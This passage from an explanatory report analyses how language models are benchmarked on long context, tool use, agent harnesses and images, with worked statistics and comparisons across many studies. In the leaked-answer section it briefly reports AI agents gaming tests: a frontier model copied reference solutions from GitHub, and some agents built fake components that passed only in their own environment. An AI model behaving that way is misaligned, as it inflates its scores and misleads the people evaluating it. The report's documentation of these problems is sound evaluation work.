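| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.8 (1) | 68.5 (2) | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 (2) | 70.5 (1) | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 (3) | 67.8 (3) | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 (4) | 58.2 (8) | 21.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 72.0 (7) | 63.1 (5) | 12.3% |
| GLM-4.7, without reasoning | 39.9 (25) | 15.8 (26) | 60.5% |

Mean decay across the 26 models was 24.3%. Twenty models changed rank between the two ranges, seven of them by two places or more. The swap at the top is weak evidence, since the leaders are 0.7 points apart at 128K and each score has a margin of error of about 1.5. GPT-5.2's fall is much clearer. Its retrieval score dropped from 88 to 47 and its document question-answering score from 75 to 31, while its score for learning from examples was still 98 at the longer range.

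The decay figures mix several effects. The holistic score, which makes up a third of the overall score, is the same in both ranges, so that third cannot fall. GPT-5.2 lost 33% of its foundational score but only 21% overall. Truncation also affects the figures, because Huang and colleagues cut text from the middle of any input that exceeded a model's window. Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 200K window, fell from 66 at 128K to 54 at 256K, and some of that loss may come from text the model never received.

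The abilities were also partly independent. The average rank correlation between pairs of them at 128K was 0.64, but between code and retrieval it was only 0.07. Kimi K2.6 scored 36 on retrieval and 66 on code, while GPT-5.2 scored 88 on retrieval and 41 on code. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.07 is compatible with true values from about −0.3 to 0.45, so the link could still be moderate. Even so, a buyer who wants a model to read a large codebase cannot rely on the model's MRCR score.

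Running all of ATLAS takes about 1.7 billion input tokens per model, which would cost around $8,600 at Claude Opus 4.7's price of $5 per million. Testing only at 128K uses 14.5% of the tokens and produces almost the same ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.977. This is good enough for screening new models, but it cannot detect a collapse at longer lengths like that of GPT-5.2.

### Agents whose context grows

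All of these tests give the model its whole input at once. An agent starts with a short instruction and fills its own context as it calls tools and reads the results. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tests this situation. In one task, the agent collects exam dates from a course website and emails and enters them in a spreadsheet. To lengthen the task, the researchers add courses, announcements and emails but keep the instruction the same. They measure length by the number of tokens an agent would have to read to see all the relevant information.

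The benchmark has 15 tasks with five variations each, or 75 runs per length. These are the success rates in per cent.

| Model | 8K | 32K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

Claude Opus 4.5 leads GPT-5.2 by 24 points at 8K. GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead at 128K and 256K, but with 75 runs, those leads could be due to chance.

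Zeng and colleagues found errors in the long runs that were rare in short ones. One agent looked at the first 100 products in a shop that had more than 200, found no match and stopped. Another read a machine's vibration level correctly as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. For most models, the number of tool calls stopped growing once the environment reached 96K, although the amount to read kept increasing.

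However, length itself may not be the cause of the falling scores. An agent succeeds only if its final result is entirely correct, and a larger environment can give it more records to get right. The success rate can then fall even if the agent handles each record as reliably as before, as with the test that put ten additions in one question.

The harness also affects the results. At 128K, GPT-5.2's score rose from 38.7% to 49.3% when it could write a script that called the tools and returned only the final output, which kept intermediate results out of its context. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 34.0% to 49.3% with Anthropic's version of this feature, but only to 40.0% with the researchers' version. In Anthropic's general agent harness, it fell to 26.7%. Reports of an agent's long-context score should therefore name the harness.

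### The length at which accuracy falls to 80%

Epoch AI turns the curve into an effective context length. For each model, it fits a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length and finds where the line crosses 80%. It does this on two benchmarks, Fiction.liveBench (which tests story comprehension) and two-needle MRCR, and averages the two lengths. If a model has results on only one benchmark, Epoch AI estimates the other length from the general relationship between the two, which is fairly loose.

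A length in tokens is easier to picture than an area under a curve, but it is much noisier. Google released four versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro within a three-month period in 2025, and Epoch AI's length estimates for them differ by a factor of 64.

| Release date | 80% length in tokens |
|---|---|
| March 25 | 122,505 |
| April 9 | 13,643 |
| May 6 | 25,747 |
| June 5 | 876,930 |

The first two versions both have March 25 in their names, which suggests that they are the same or nearly the same model, but the estimate for one is nine times the estimate for the other.

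When accuracy falls slowly with length, a small error in measured accuracy causes a large error in the estimated length. Suppose a model scores 92% at 8K and loses two points with every doubling. It falls to 80% after six doublings, at 512K. If its measured scores were four points lower at every length, it would fall to 80% after four doublings, at 128K. With a loss of eight points per doubling, the same error would change the estimate only from about 23K to 16K. The measure therefore becomes less reliable as models get better at handling length, because their accuracy falls more slowly.

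The highest value, 876,930 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro, also lies beyond the tested lengths. It is the average of two lengths, which must add up to about 1.75 million. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts about one million tokens, so if the MRCR length is within that window, the Fiction.liveBench length has to be at least 750,000, and that test stops at 192K. Epoch AI acknowledges that its extrapolations past 192K are less reliable. The next highest values, 142,000 for a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and 126,000 for OpenAI's o3, are below 192K, although one of the two lengths behind each average may not be.

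The longest context at which a model still scores 80% also depends on the difficulty of the test. The June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scores above 80% on eight-needle MRCR only at 8K. A forecaster could describe its effective context length as 8K or 877K, depending on the test.

### The drop from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in 2026 as an upgrade to Opus 4.6, scored higher than Opus 4.6 on coding and far lower on MRCR.

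| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 80.8% | 87.6% |
| Harder software tasks (SWE-bench Pro) | 53.4% | 64.3% |
| MRCR, eight needles, 256K | 91.9% | 59.2% |
| MRCR, eight needles, 1M | 78.3% | 32.2% |

The blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* attributes these figures to Anthropic's system card, the testing report a developer publishes when it releases a model. *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, by another blogger, thezvi, gives the same MRCR scores for 256K and also mentions a fall at 1M.

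One explanation is the thinking budget. Opus 4.6 could spend up to 64K tokens on thinking before it answered, while Opus 4.7 has no fixed budget and sets its own thinking length. As thezvi understands it, Opus 4.6 got its high MRCR score by thinking at a length Opus 4.7 does not support. Other evidence makes this plausible. Jain and Velingker found that GPT-5.4 did much better on their search task with more output tokens. Epoch AI's data lists Claude Sonnet 4 twice, with 80% lengths of 2,600 and 13,500 tokens. The entry with the longer length is labelled "8k", apparently for a thinking budget of 8,000 tokens.

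Alternatively, MRCR may be a poor test of what users need. Few people ask a model to reproduce the third of eight near-identical poems, and the weak correlation between code and retrieval in ATLAS is consistent with a model getting better at one and worse at the other. thezvi quotes a user who coded with 400K to 500K tokens in context without trouble, and another who found that Opus 4.7 was the first model to consistently understand their 160-kilobyte story. These reports are weak evidence because neither user ran a controlled comparison, and the story is only about 40K tokens long.

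Opus 4.7 may also have lost some ability to keep track of similar passages. Its scores on two search tests fell slightly as well, from 83.7% to 79.3% on BrowseComp and from 91.3% to 89.1% on DeepSearchQA. But a shorter thinking budget could have caused those declines too.

A change in how text is split into tokens explains little of the drop. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 splits the same text into up to 1.35 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6, so a text of 256K tokens for the old model could be 346K for the new one. Opus 4.6's score fell 13.6 points between 256K and 1M, or 6.8 points each time the length doubled. At that rate, a text 1.35 times as long would lower the score by about 3 points, but the actual drop at 256K was 33 points.

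Running both models with the same amount of thinking would show how much of the drop comes from the thinking budget. The budget is the best-supported explanation so far. But even if it explains the whole drop, users of Opus 4.7 cannot restore the old setting, so they have a weaker model for work that resembles MRCR.

On GraphWalks, with inputs between 256K and 1M tokens, Opus 4.7 scored 58.6% on breadth-first search and about 76% on finding parents, according to thezvi. Both tasks used the same range of lengths, so the gap comes from what the model has to do with the graph. Each score pools all lengths in that range, so we can't tell from it whether accuracy declined steadily or collapsed near 1M.

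## Measuring tool use

Tool use can mean that a model writes correct tool calls, that it finishes tasks that need tools, or that having a tool raises its score. Each needs its own test. Suppose a user asks which of two suppliers was cheaper last year. One model writes a correct query to the invoice database but then compares the wrong columns, so it would pass a test of tool calls but fail the task. Another model gets the right answer, but only because the user's message already contained the prices, so access to the database didn't raise its score.

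### Correct tool calls

One test in the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard checks a model's function calls without running them. The model reads a request and descriptions of the available functions, then writes a call. A program compares the call with a specification to check that it names the right function and supplies valid arguments. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, tested this program on five prepared answers to each of 400 questions. It accepted every correct call and rejected every faulty one, including those with wrong names or empty arguments.

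The scorer is therefore sound for what it covers. But a valid call can still fail when it runs, for instance because the requested record doesn't exist. The test also doesn't show whether the model could have used the result.

### Finishing tasks with real tools

Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Atlas*, tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks that need working tools. The models reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software, in which each "server" offers a set of related tools. MCP-Atlas has 36 real servers with 220 tools between them, including web search, maps, Slack, GitHub, databases and financial data. (Other tests have models work through the screen, such as OSWorld, where they operate a desktop computer.)

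In each task, the model can choose from between 6 and 37 tools, about 15 on average, and needs about four of them. The request doesn't include the tools' names, so the model has to work out which to use and in what order. Nearly all the tasks (98.6%) need tools from at least two servers.

Each task has a list of facts that a correct answer must contain, 4.7 on average. A language model judge gives 1 point for each fact the answer states, half a point for a partly stated one and nothing for a missing one. The answer passes if the average is at least 0.75. With five facts, an answer that states three fully and two partly scores 0.8 and passes. If it leaves out one of the partly stated facts, it scores 0.7 and fails. Tool calls earn no credit, so a model can take any route to the answer.

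Meta's Muse Spark had the highest pass rate at 82.2%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 79.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 78.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest at 40.2%. The order at the top is uncertain because it depends on which model judges the answers. Bandi and colleagues had three different models judge all the answers, and each tested model's score varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points between judges. Opus 4.7 came second, third or fifth depending on the judge.

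### Why a tool-use score is largely a reasoning score

An automated system then assigned one main cause to each of the roughly 6,900 failures. It attributed 36.7% to tool calls, where the model used no tool, picked the wrong one, filled in the parameters incorrectly or failed to recover from an error. It classed the other 63.3% as cognitive. The most common of these was stopping too early (18.7% of all failures), followed by misunderstanding the task (15.1%) and combining the evidence wrongly (12.0%). Incorrect parameters, which a test of calls alone would catch, caused only 6.9%.

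Multiplying these shares by a model's failure rate gives the points it lost to each kind of failure.

| Model | Pass rate | Points lost to tool calls | Points lost to cognitive failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 82.2% | 4.8 | 13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.1% | 7.2 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.6% | 7.0 | 22.4 |
| o3 Pro | 44.5% | 32.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2% | 27.9 | 31.9 |

If Muse Spark had made no tool-call errors, its score would have risen by at most 4.8 points. It leads GPT-5.4 by 11.6 points, and about 9 of those come from having fewer cognitive failures. Among strong models, a higher score mostly reflects better reasoning about a task and its evidence. A forecaster who adds separate gains for reasoning and for "tool use" therefore risks counting the same improvement twice.

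Among the weaker models, o3 Pro trails Muse Spark by 37.7 points on MCP-Atlas, and tool-call failures account for 27 of those points. o3 Pro is strong at mathematics and coding, but it called no tool in 40% of its failures. For a model like this, MCP-Atlas largely measures whether it calls a tool at all.

The 63.3% figure depends on how failures are divided between the two groups. Choosing the wrong tool is arguably a reasoning error too, and counting it as one would raise the cognitive share. Stopping early may be more of a habit than a limit on reasoning. It caused 41.4% of GPT-5.4's failures but only 3.6% of GPT-5.5's, and a general improvement in reasoning probably wouldn't produce such a sudden change. A more direct test would give the model the outputs of the right tool calls and ask only for the answer. If its score barely rose, reasoning would be the bottleneck.

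### Tool uplift

Tool uplift is the difference between a model's scores with and without a tool. To measure it, testers run the model on the same questions several times with the tool and several times without it, keeping the token budget, reasoning setting, grader and rest of the harness the same. For each question, they subtract the success rate without the tool from the success rate with it, then average these differences to get the uplift.

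Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview compares the model's scores with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. According to a web summary of the card, *Humanity's Last Exam*, the model scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. The uplift is 7.9 points, or 0.33 in log-odds, and the failure rate fell by 18% (7.9 / 43.2).

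If the two scores came from separate samples of 2,500 questions, the difference would have a margin of error of 2.7 points. Comparing the results question by question narrows that margin, because only the questions whose result changed add uncertainty. Suppose the tools turned 300 failures into successes and 102 successes into failures, a net gain of 198 questions, or 7.9 points. The margin of error is then about 1.5 points. Repeated runs would show how many of the 102 losses were due to chance and how many occurred because searching misled the model.

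However, some of the 7.9-point gain may come from a larger token budget rather than from tools. The version with tools could search the web, fetch pages and run code, but it could also summarize its own context every 50,000 tokens and continue for up to three million tokens. The version without tools only reasoned. Testing a version with no tools but the same summarizing and three-million-token limit would separate the two effects. If that version scored 59%, the budget would account for 2.2 points and the tools for 5.7.

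Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a cleaner comparison. Anthropic ran two models on three image-reading tests, with and without a simple cropping tool. It used the maximum effort setting throughout and averaged the results over five runs.

| Test | Model | Without tool | With tool | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures from biology papers (FigQA) | Opus 4.5 | 56.6% | 69.4% | 12.8 |
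| | Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 78.3% | 20.3 |
| Scientific charts (CharXiv) | Opus 4.5 | 65.7% | 68.7% | 3.0 |
| | Opus 4.6 | 68.5% | 77.4% | 8.9 |
| College-level questions with images (MMMU-Pro) | Opus 4.5 | 70.6% | 73.9% | 3.3 |
| | Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 77.3% | 3.4 |

On FigQA, Opus 4.6 scores only 1.4 points higher than Opus 4.5 without the tool, but 8.9 points higher with it. Most of the improvement came from using the tool better, which a forecaster who followed only the scores without tools would have missed. On MMMU-Pro, the uplift from tools hardly changed between the two models. Uplift therefore depends on the model, tool and test together, so a figure from one test is a poor guide to the uplift on another.

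Uplift can also be negative. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from the software company Vercel, whose agent went from 80% to 100% on its tasks after the company cut its tools from 15 to two. Researchers can express uplift as the extra training compute needed for the same gain, which lets them compare the effect of tools with that of better data.

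### Large harness effects

An uplift study holds the harness fixed. Comparisons between models often don't, and the harness is then the main confounder.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues give an example from SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. This 9.5-point gap is about twice the 4.9-point spread between the six leading models within SEAL. These figures come from a leaderboard run by Morph, a vendor of coding tools, not from a controlled experiment. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness made for software work and 34% in a general-purpose one.

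Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tested three models in the four harnesses that come with τ-bench, a test of customer-service tasks. Switching harnesses changed one model's score by as much as 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, they ran only 15 tasks per combination, once each, so the largest change amounts to four tasks, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

A developer's own harness can produce a similar gap. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also list Grok 4, which scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in the SWE-agent harness and between 72% and 75% in the one made by its developer, xAI. Anyone who compared an earlier model's SWE-agent score with the xAI figure would mistake the gain from the harness for progress in the model.

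A harness can also hide the differences between models. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues examined ComtradeBench, a test in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. Kimi and Claude models both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results, which left the models almost nothing to decide. The scorer also checked only the format of the records, not their content, so invented records scored as high as real ones. When the researchers left those decisions to the models and compared the submitted records with the true ones, eight models scored between zero and 0.974.

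### A small harness effect on SWE-Bench Pro V2

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found much smaller differences. They first repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, many of which rejected correct solutions, leaving 642. They then ran three open-weight models in three harnesses. The mini-swe-agent harness gives the model only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

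| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 varied by less than two points between harnesses, and Inkling's by 7.5. Dan and colleagues also calculated how much of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded was explained by each factor. The task explained 31.7%, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. A further 0.4% came from some models suiting some harnesses better than others, and the remaining 65% was variation between attempts that none of these factors explained.

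### Splitting the variance

To find out how much of a difference in scores comes from the model and how much from the harness, testers have to vary both. The smallest design runs two models in two harnesses, with the same tasks, budget and grader for all four combinations.

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 62 | 61 |
| Model B | 52 | 66 | 59 |
| Average | 56 | 64 | 60 |

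Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

The overall mean is 60. Model A averages 61, so its effect is +1, and model B's is −1. The harness effects are −4 for X and +4 for Y. These effects alone would give model A a score of 60 + 1 − 4 = 57 in harness X. It actually scores 60, so the interaction is +3. The interaction is −3 for A in Y, −3 for B in X and +3 for B in Y.

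Squaring the effects and adding them up over the four combinations splits the variance.

| Source | Calculation | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 × 1² | 4 | 4% |
| Harness | 4 × 4² | 64 | 62% |
| Interaction | 4 × 3² | 36 | 35% |
| Total | | 104 | 100% |

The interaction between model and harness matters most to someone choosing a model. Model A beats model B by eight points in harness X but loses by four in harness Y, so testers who used only X would report a different winner from testers who used only Y.

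If testers run each combination of model and harness only once, chance differences get counted as part of the interaction between the two. Repeated runs let testers estimate chance separately. Wang and colleagues ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The harness and its interaction with the model together explained about a quarter of the variance in scores. Harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent gave an answer than in how good the answers were on questions answered under every harness.

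### Why 9.5 points and 0.3% can both be true

Most of the apparent conflict comes from the difference between single attempts and averages. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, so at a success rate of about 50%, the variance of single attempts is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Opus 4.5's two scores on SWE-bench Pro are 9.5 points apart, so each lies 4.75 points from their midpoint, and the variance between harnesses is 0.0475² = 0.0023. The harness would therefore explain 0.0023 / 0.25 = 0.9% of the variance in single attempts, even though a 9.5-point difference would reorder a leaderboard.

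Comparing averages removes most of the variation between tasks and attempts, because every combination gets the same tasks and luck largely cancels over hundreds of them. This table splits the variance among the nine averages in each of two 3×3 experiments. One is the V2 grid. In the other, Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks in a minimal, an improved and a full harness.

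| | Dan and colleagues | Zhang, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Range of scores | 84–98% | 52–66% |
| Model | 80% | 3% |
| Harness | 8.5% | 87.5% |
| Interaction | 11.5% | 9.5% |

On V2, the harness and the interaction now account for 20% of the variance instead of less than 1%. But the two experiments still disagree widely, largely because the researchers chose their models and harnesses differently. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, which kept the model's share small. They also designed their harnesses to differ, from one with no error recovery to one that checks its own work at every step. Dan and colleagues compared three working products and included a clearly weaker model, Inkling. Without Inkling, the model's share of the variance on V2 falls from 80% to 33%, although the remaining differences are so small that they could be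 noise.

Scores near 100% also leave little room for a harness to help. GLM-5.3 fails fewer than 5% of V2 tasks in each of the three harnesses, so even a perfect harness could not add five points. Stronger models may depend less on the harness in general. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. Average scores varied between harnesses by 5 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and by 39 points for Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest. Models with higher average scores tended to vary less (a rank correlation of −0.76). The researchers ran each combination only once, but each average covers 274 tasks, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 39 points.

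Repairing the benchmark may also have reduced the harness effect. In the original version, faults in the grading software could cause correct solutions to fail, and some harnesses may have run into these faults more often than others.

The harness effect depends on which harnesses and models the testers include and how close the scores are to the ceiling, so forecasters can't capture it in a single percentage. It can be negligible between good general-purpose harnesses on a nearly saturated test. If a harness lacks a feature that the task depends on, such as error recovery, the effect can be larger than the gap between leading models.

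### Ranking models and ranking systems

A buyer chooses a model and a harness together and can treat a good fit between them as a real advantage, but a forecaster who wants to track the models themselves has to treat that fit as noise. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well 22 agent benchmarks serve each purpose, using a coefficient that runs from 0 (the ranking is all noise) to 1 (the ranking would stay the same under new conditions). Rankings of complete systems scored between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84.

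More tasks would not fix this. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking within one benchmark is

reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_interaction / number of harnesses)

where each V is a variance. If the two variances are equal, a benchmark with two harnesses can't exceed 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 0.67, however many tasks it has. Using four harnesses raises the limit to 0.8. Hardy and colleagues found that unlimited tasks would improve the reliability of model rankings by no more than about 0.1 on the benchmarks they studied. Their data had only two or three harnesses per benchmark, so money spent on more harnesses would often do more good than money spent on more tasks.

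### Answers leaked on the web

A model with web access may find the answer to a test question on a page that discusses the test. This inflates the measured uplift, because only the version with tools can find the page. If Claude Mythos Preview had copied answers to 50 questions of Humanity's Last Exam that it would otherwise have failed, its true uplift would be 5.9 points instead of 7.9.

Anthropic blocks known sources of leaked answers, has a model review every transcript, and marks confirmed cases of leaked answers as wrong, but it still had to correct its results for Claude Opus 4.6. On BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions that require searching the web, an improved check found three more leaked answers in the best single-agent run, lowering that score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The check found 11 in a multi-agent run. Anthropic blocked the sources and reran those questions, and the agents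 got eight of them right without the leak, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. The same kind of check lowered the Humanity's Last Exam score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%.

These corrections are tiny, but they cover only the leaks that a second check found after a first had removed some. Anthropic also rechecked only the best of its single-agent BrowseComp runs. Without any protection against leaks, the effect can be far larger. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of them. The other 114 make up 16% of the benchmark's 731 tasks.

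Coding tests can prevent leaks by cutting off the internet. Dan and colleagues allow the agent to contact only the model itself, and they test its changes in a fresh copy of the software environment. The fresh copy matters because some agents that could not download a missing component built a fake one, which passed in the agent's own environment but failed in the fresh copy. Browsing tests need the web, so their testers rely on blocklists and transcript reviews, which will miss some leaks.

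### Unequal budgets

Agents often do better when they can work for longer. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on BrowseComp kept rising as the token limit increased from one million to ten million, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not improve with a higher limit. The gap between the two models therefore depends on the limit the tester sets, and a comparison at one million tokens understates what Opus 4.6 can do.

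Developers' own charts can compare models run with different budgets. On DeepSearchQA, another search test, Anthropic ran its models with up to ten million tokens at maximum effort and compared them with Gemini and GPT models that Kaggle had run in its own setup. Some of the difference in scores may come from the setup.

A model can also get similar scores in two harnesses while using very different numbers of tokens. On V2, Kimi K3 scored 96.0% in Pi with 1.3 million tokens per solved task, and 97.5% in mini-swe-agent with 2.6 million. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol cost almost three times as much in the Nanobot harness as in OpenClaw, but completed fewer tasks in full. Testers should publish the token limit and average token use along with the score.

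### Single runs and reliability

A single run over many tasks can give a good estimate of a model's average success rate, but it doesn't show whether the model would succeed again on the same task. A model that scores 70% may solve the same 70% of the tasks every time or solve each task 70% of the time, and only repeated runs can distinguish these cases.

Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 five times on WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites. The model's average score was 68.0%, and it solved 74.0% of the tasks at least once. If it had a 68% chance of solving each task on every run, it would have solved 99.7% of them at least once (1 − 0.32⁵), so its successes must be concentrated on certain tasks. From the two published figures, it must have solved between 44% and 66% of the tasks all five times. That range is more useful than the 74% figure to a company that needs an agent to work every time.

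Averages can rank models in the wrong order for such a company. On the repaired version of ComtradeBench, with 50 runs per model, GPT-5 averaged 0.930 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.924. Haiku's worst run scored 0.787, while GPT-5's worst scored zero.

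## Measuring multimodal ability

A model can score well on an image benchmark without using the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from MMMU-Pro, a set of 1,730 college-level questions about charts, diagrams and pictures. GPT-5.1 still answered 48% of the questions correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing among four options. A tester has to find out how much the images contributed to a score before treating it as a measure of vision.

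### Running the blind baseline

The blind baseline is the score a model gets when the tester withholds the image. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) measured it on several benchmarks, including MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro. GPT-4V scored 53.6% on MMMU with images and 45.1% without. The open model Sphinx-X-MoE scored 44.8% with images and 43.6% without, so the images added only 1.2 points. The text-only model it was built from scored 25.7%, which suggests that test questions had leaked into the multimodal training data.

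Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, tried to remove such shortcuts. They cut questions that at least three of four text-only models could usually answer, and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. They also made a version with each question shown inside a screenshot or photo. GPT-4o scored 64.7% with four options, 54.0% with ten and 49.7% on the screenshots and photos. About half of the drop from four options to ten comes from fewer lucky guesses, since correcting both scores for guessing gives 53% and 47%.

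The filtering works less well for newer models. GPT-5.1 scored 48% on the filtered questions without seeing the images, though with four answer options. Newer models know more than the ones Yue and colleagues used for filtering, and the questions have been public since 2024. Testers therefore need to rerun the baseline without images for every model.

How a tester withholds the image also changes the result. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 questions with the image left out, either without comment or with a note that it was missing and a request to guess. The model did better in 23 of 30 MMMU-Pro subjects when the missing image wasn't mentioned, and worse in five. On one language task in *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025), GPT-4o scored 70% with no image, 63% with an empty one and 27% with an unrelated one. Using an unrelated image is a different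 kind of test, because it can mislead a model that looks at it.

Refusals can make a blind baseline too low. Without images, GPT-4 Turbo scored 10% on the SEED benchmark, well below the chance score of 24%. It scored 27% after seeing two worked examples, which make refusals rarer. A tester should leave out the image without telling the model, require an answer, and count refusals separately. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) adds a control that keeps the image and the answer options but removes the question. A model that still does well is probably using clues in the options.

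Even a careful baseline can miss shortcuts that a model would learn from similar questions. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) trained a blind model on the text of some test questions and tested it on the others. Its score on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning, rose by 17.9 points. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

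### Splitting a score into its parts

Consider a four-option benchmark on which a model scores 70% with images and 45% without. Simple subtraction gives 25 points for guessing, 20 for the text and 25 for the image. But a model guesses only when it doesn't know the answer, so it gets fewer points from luck as it solves more questions. The correction for guessing gives the share of questions it actually solves:

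without the image: (0.45 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 26.7%

with the image: (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 60.0%

| Source of the score | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Solved from the text | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Solved because of the image | 60.0 − 26.7 | 33.3 |
| Lucky guesses | 70.0 − 60.0 | 10.0 |
| Total | | 70.0 |

The image contributes 33 points rather than 25, because the model would have guessed a quarter of those questions correctly without it.

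This split assumes that the model guesses evenly among the options, and that adding the image never makes it fail a question it could solve from the text. The second assumption is sometimes false. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) added image input to existing language models and found that, on a task about how much light surfaces reflect, accuracy was 14.1 points lower with the image than without it. If images lowered the score of the model in the example by 5 points in this way, they must have helped it solve 38.3% of the questions, for a net gain of 33.3 points. Testers can check for this effect by counting the questions that a model repeatedly gets right without the image and wrong with it.

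Here is the same calculation for three models on MMMU-Pro, using the results from Asadi and colleagues.

| Model | With images | Blind | Solved from text | Solved because of image | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 32.8 | 24.5 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 30.6 | 37.4 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 26.2 | 48.5 | 6.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the images' contribution nearly doubled. A forecaster who followed only the headline score would have underestimated the progress in using images. The figures are approximate. If the scores with images came from the benchmark's usual ten-option version, the image column would rise by 3.5 to 6 points, but the order would stay the same.

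Asadi and colleagues recommend deleting every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without seeing the image. This removed 75% of MMMU-Pro and left 428 questions, on which GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 72.8%. The 75% overstates how many questions models can reliably answer without the image, because it includes lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on about 58% of the questions (1 − 0.75³), and the procedure would delete all of those. Testing each question without the image several times would help separate lucky guesses from real shortcuts.

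Open-ended questions mostly prevent models from scoring by guessing. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) contains 522 questions about images and short videos. People can infer the answers at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them.

### Giving the same problem as text and as an image

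Testers can also present the same information with and without images and compare the scores. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words for visible things, such as "gas tank", with pictures in 1,516 text questions. All 42 models did worse with the pictures, losing 19.6 points on average. The losses ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B. Models trained to reason at length lost an average of 10.1 points, while the others lost 25.5.

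Two controls helped explain the loss. Adding blank white images to the original text changed accuracy by no more than a point, so longer input was not the cause. Replacing each word with an image of the word lowered accuracy much less than replacing it with a picture of the thing, so most of the loss came from difficulty recognising what the pictures showed. Two people identified the intended concept in only 92% and 89% of a sample of the pictures, so unclear pictures may explain part of the best models' small losses.

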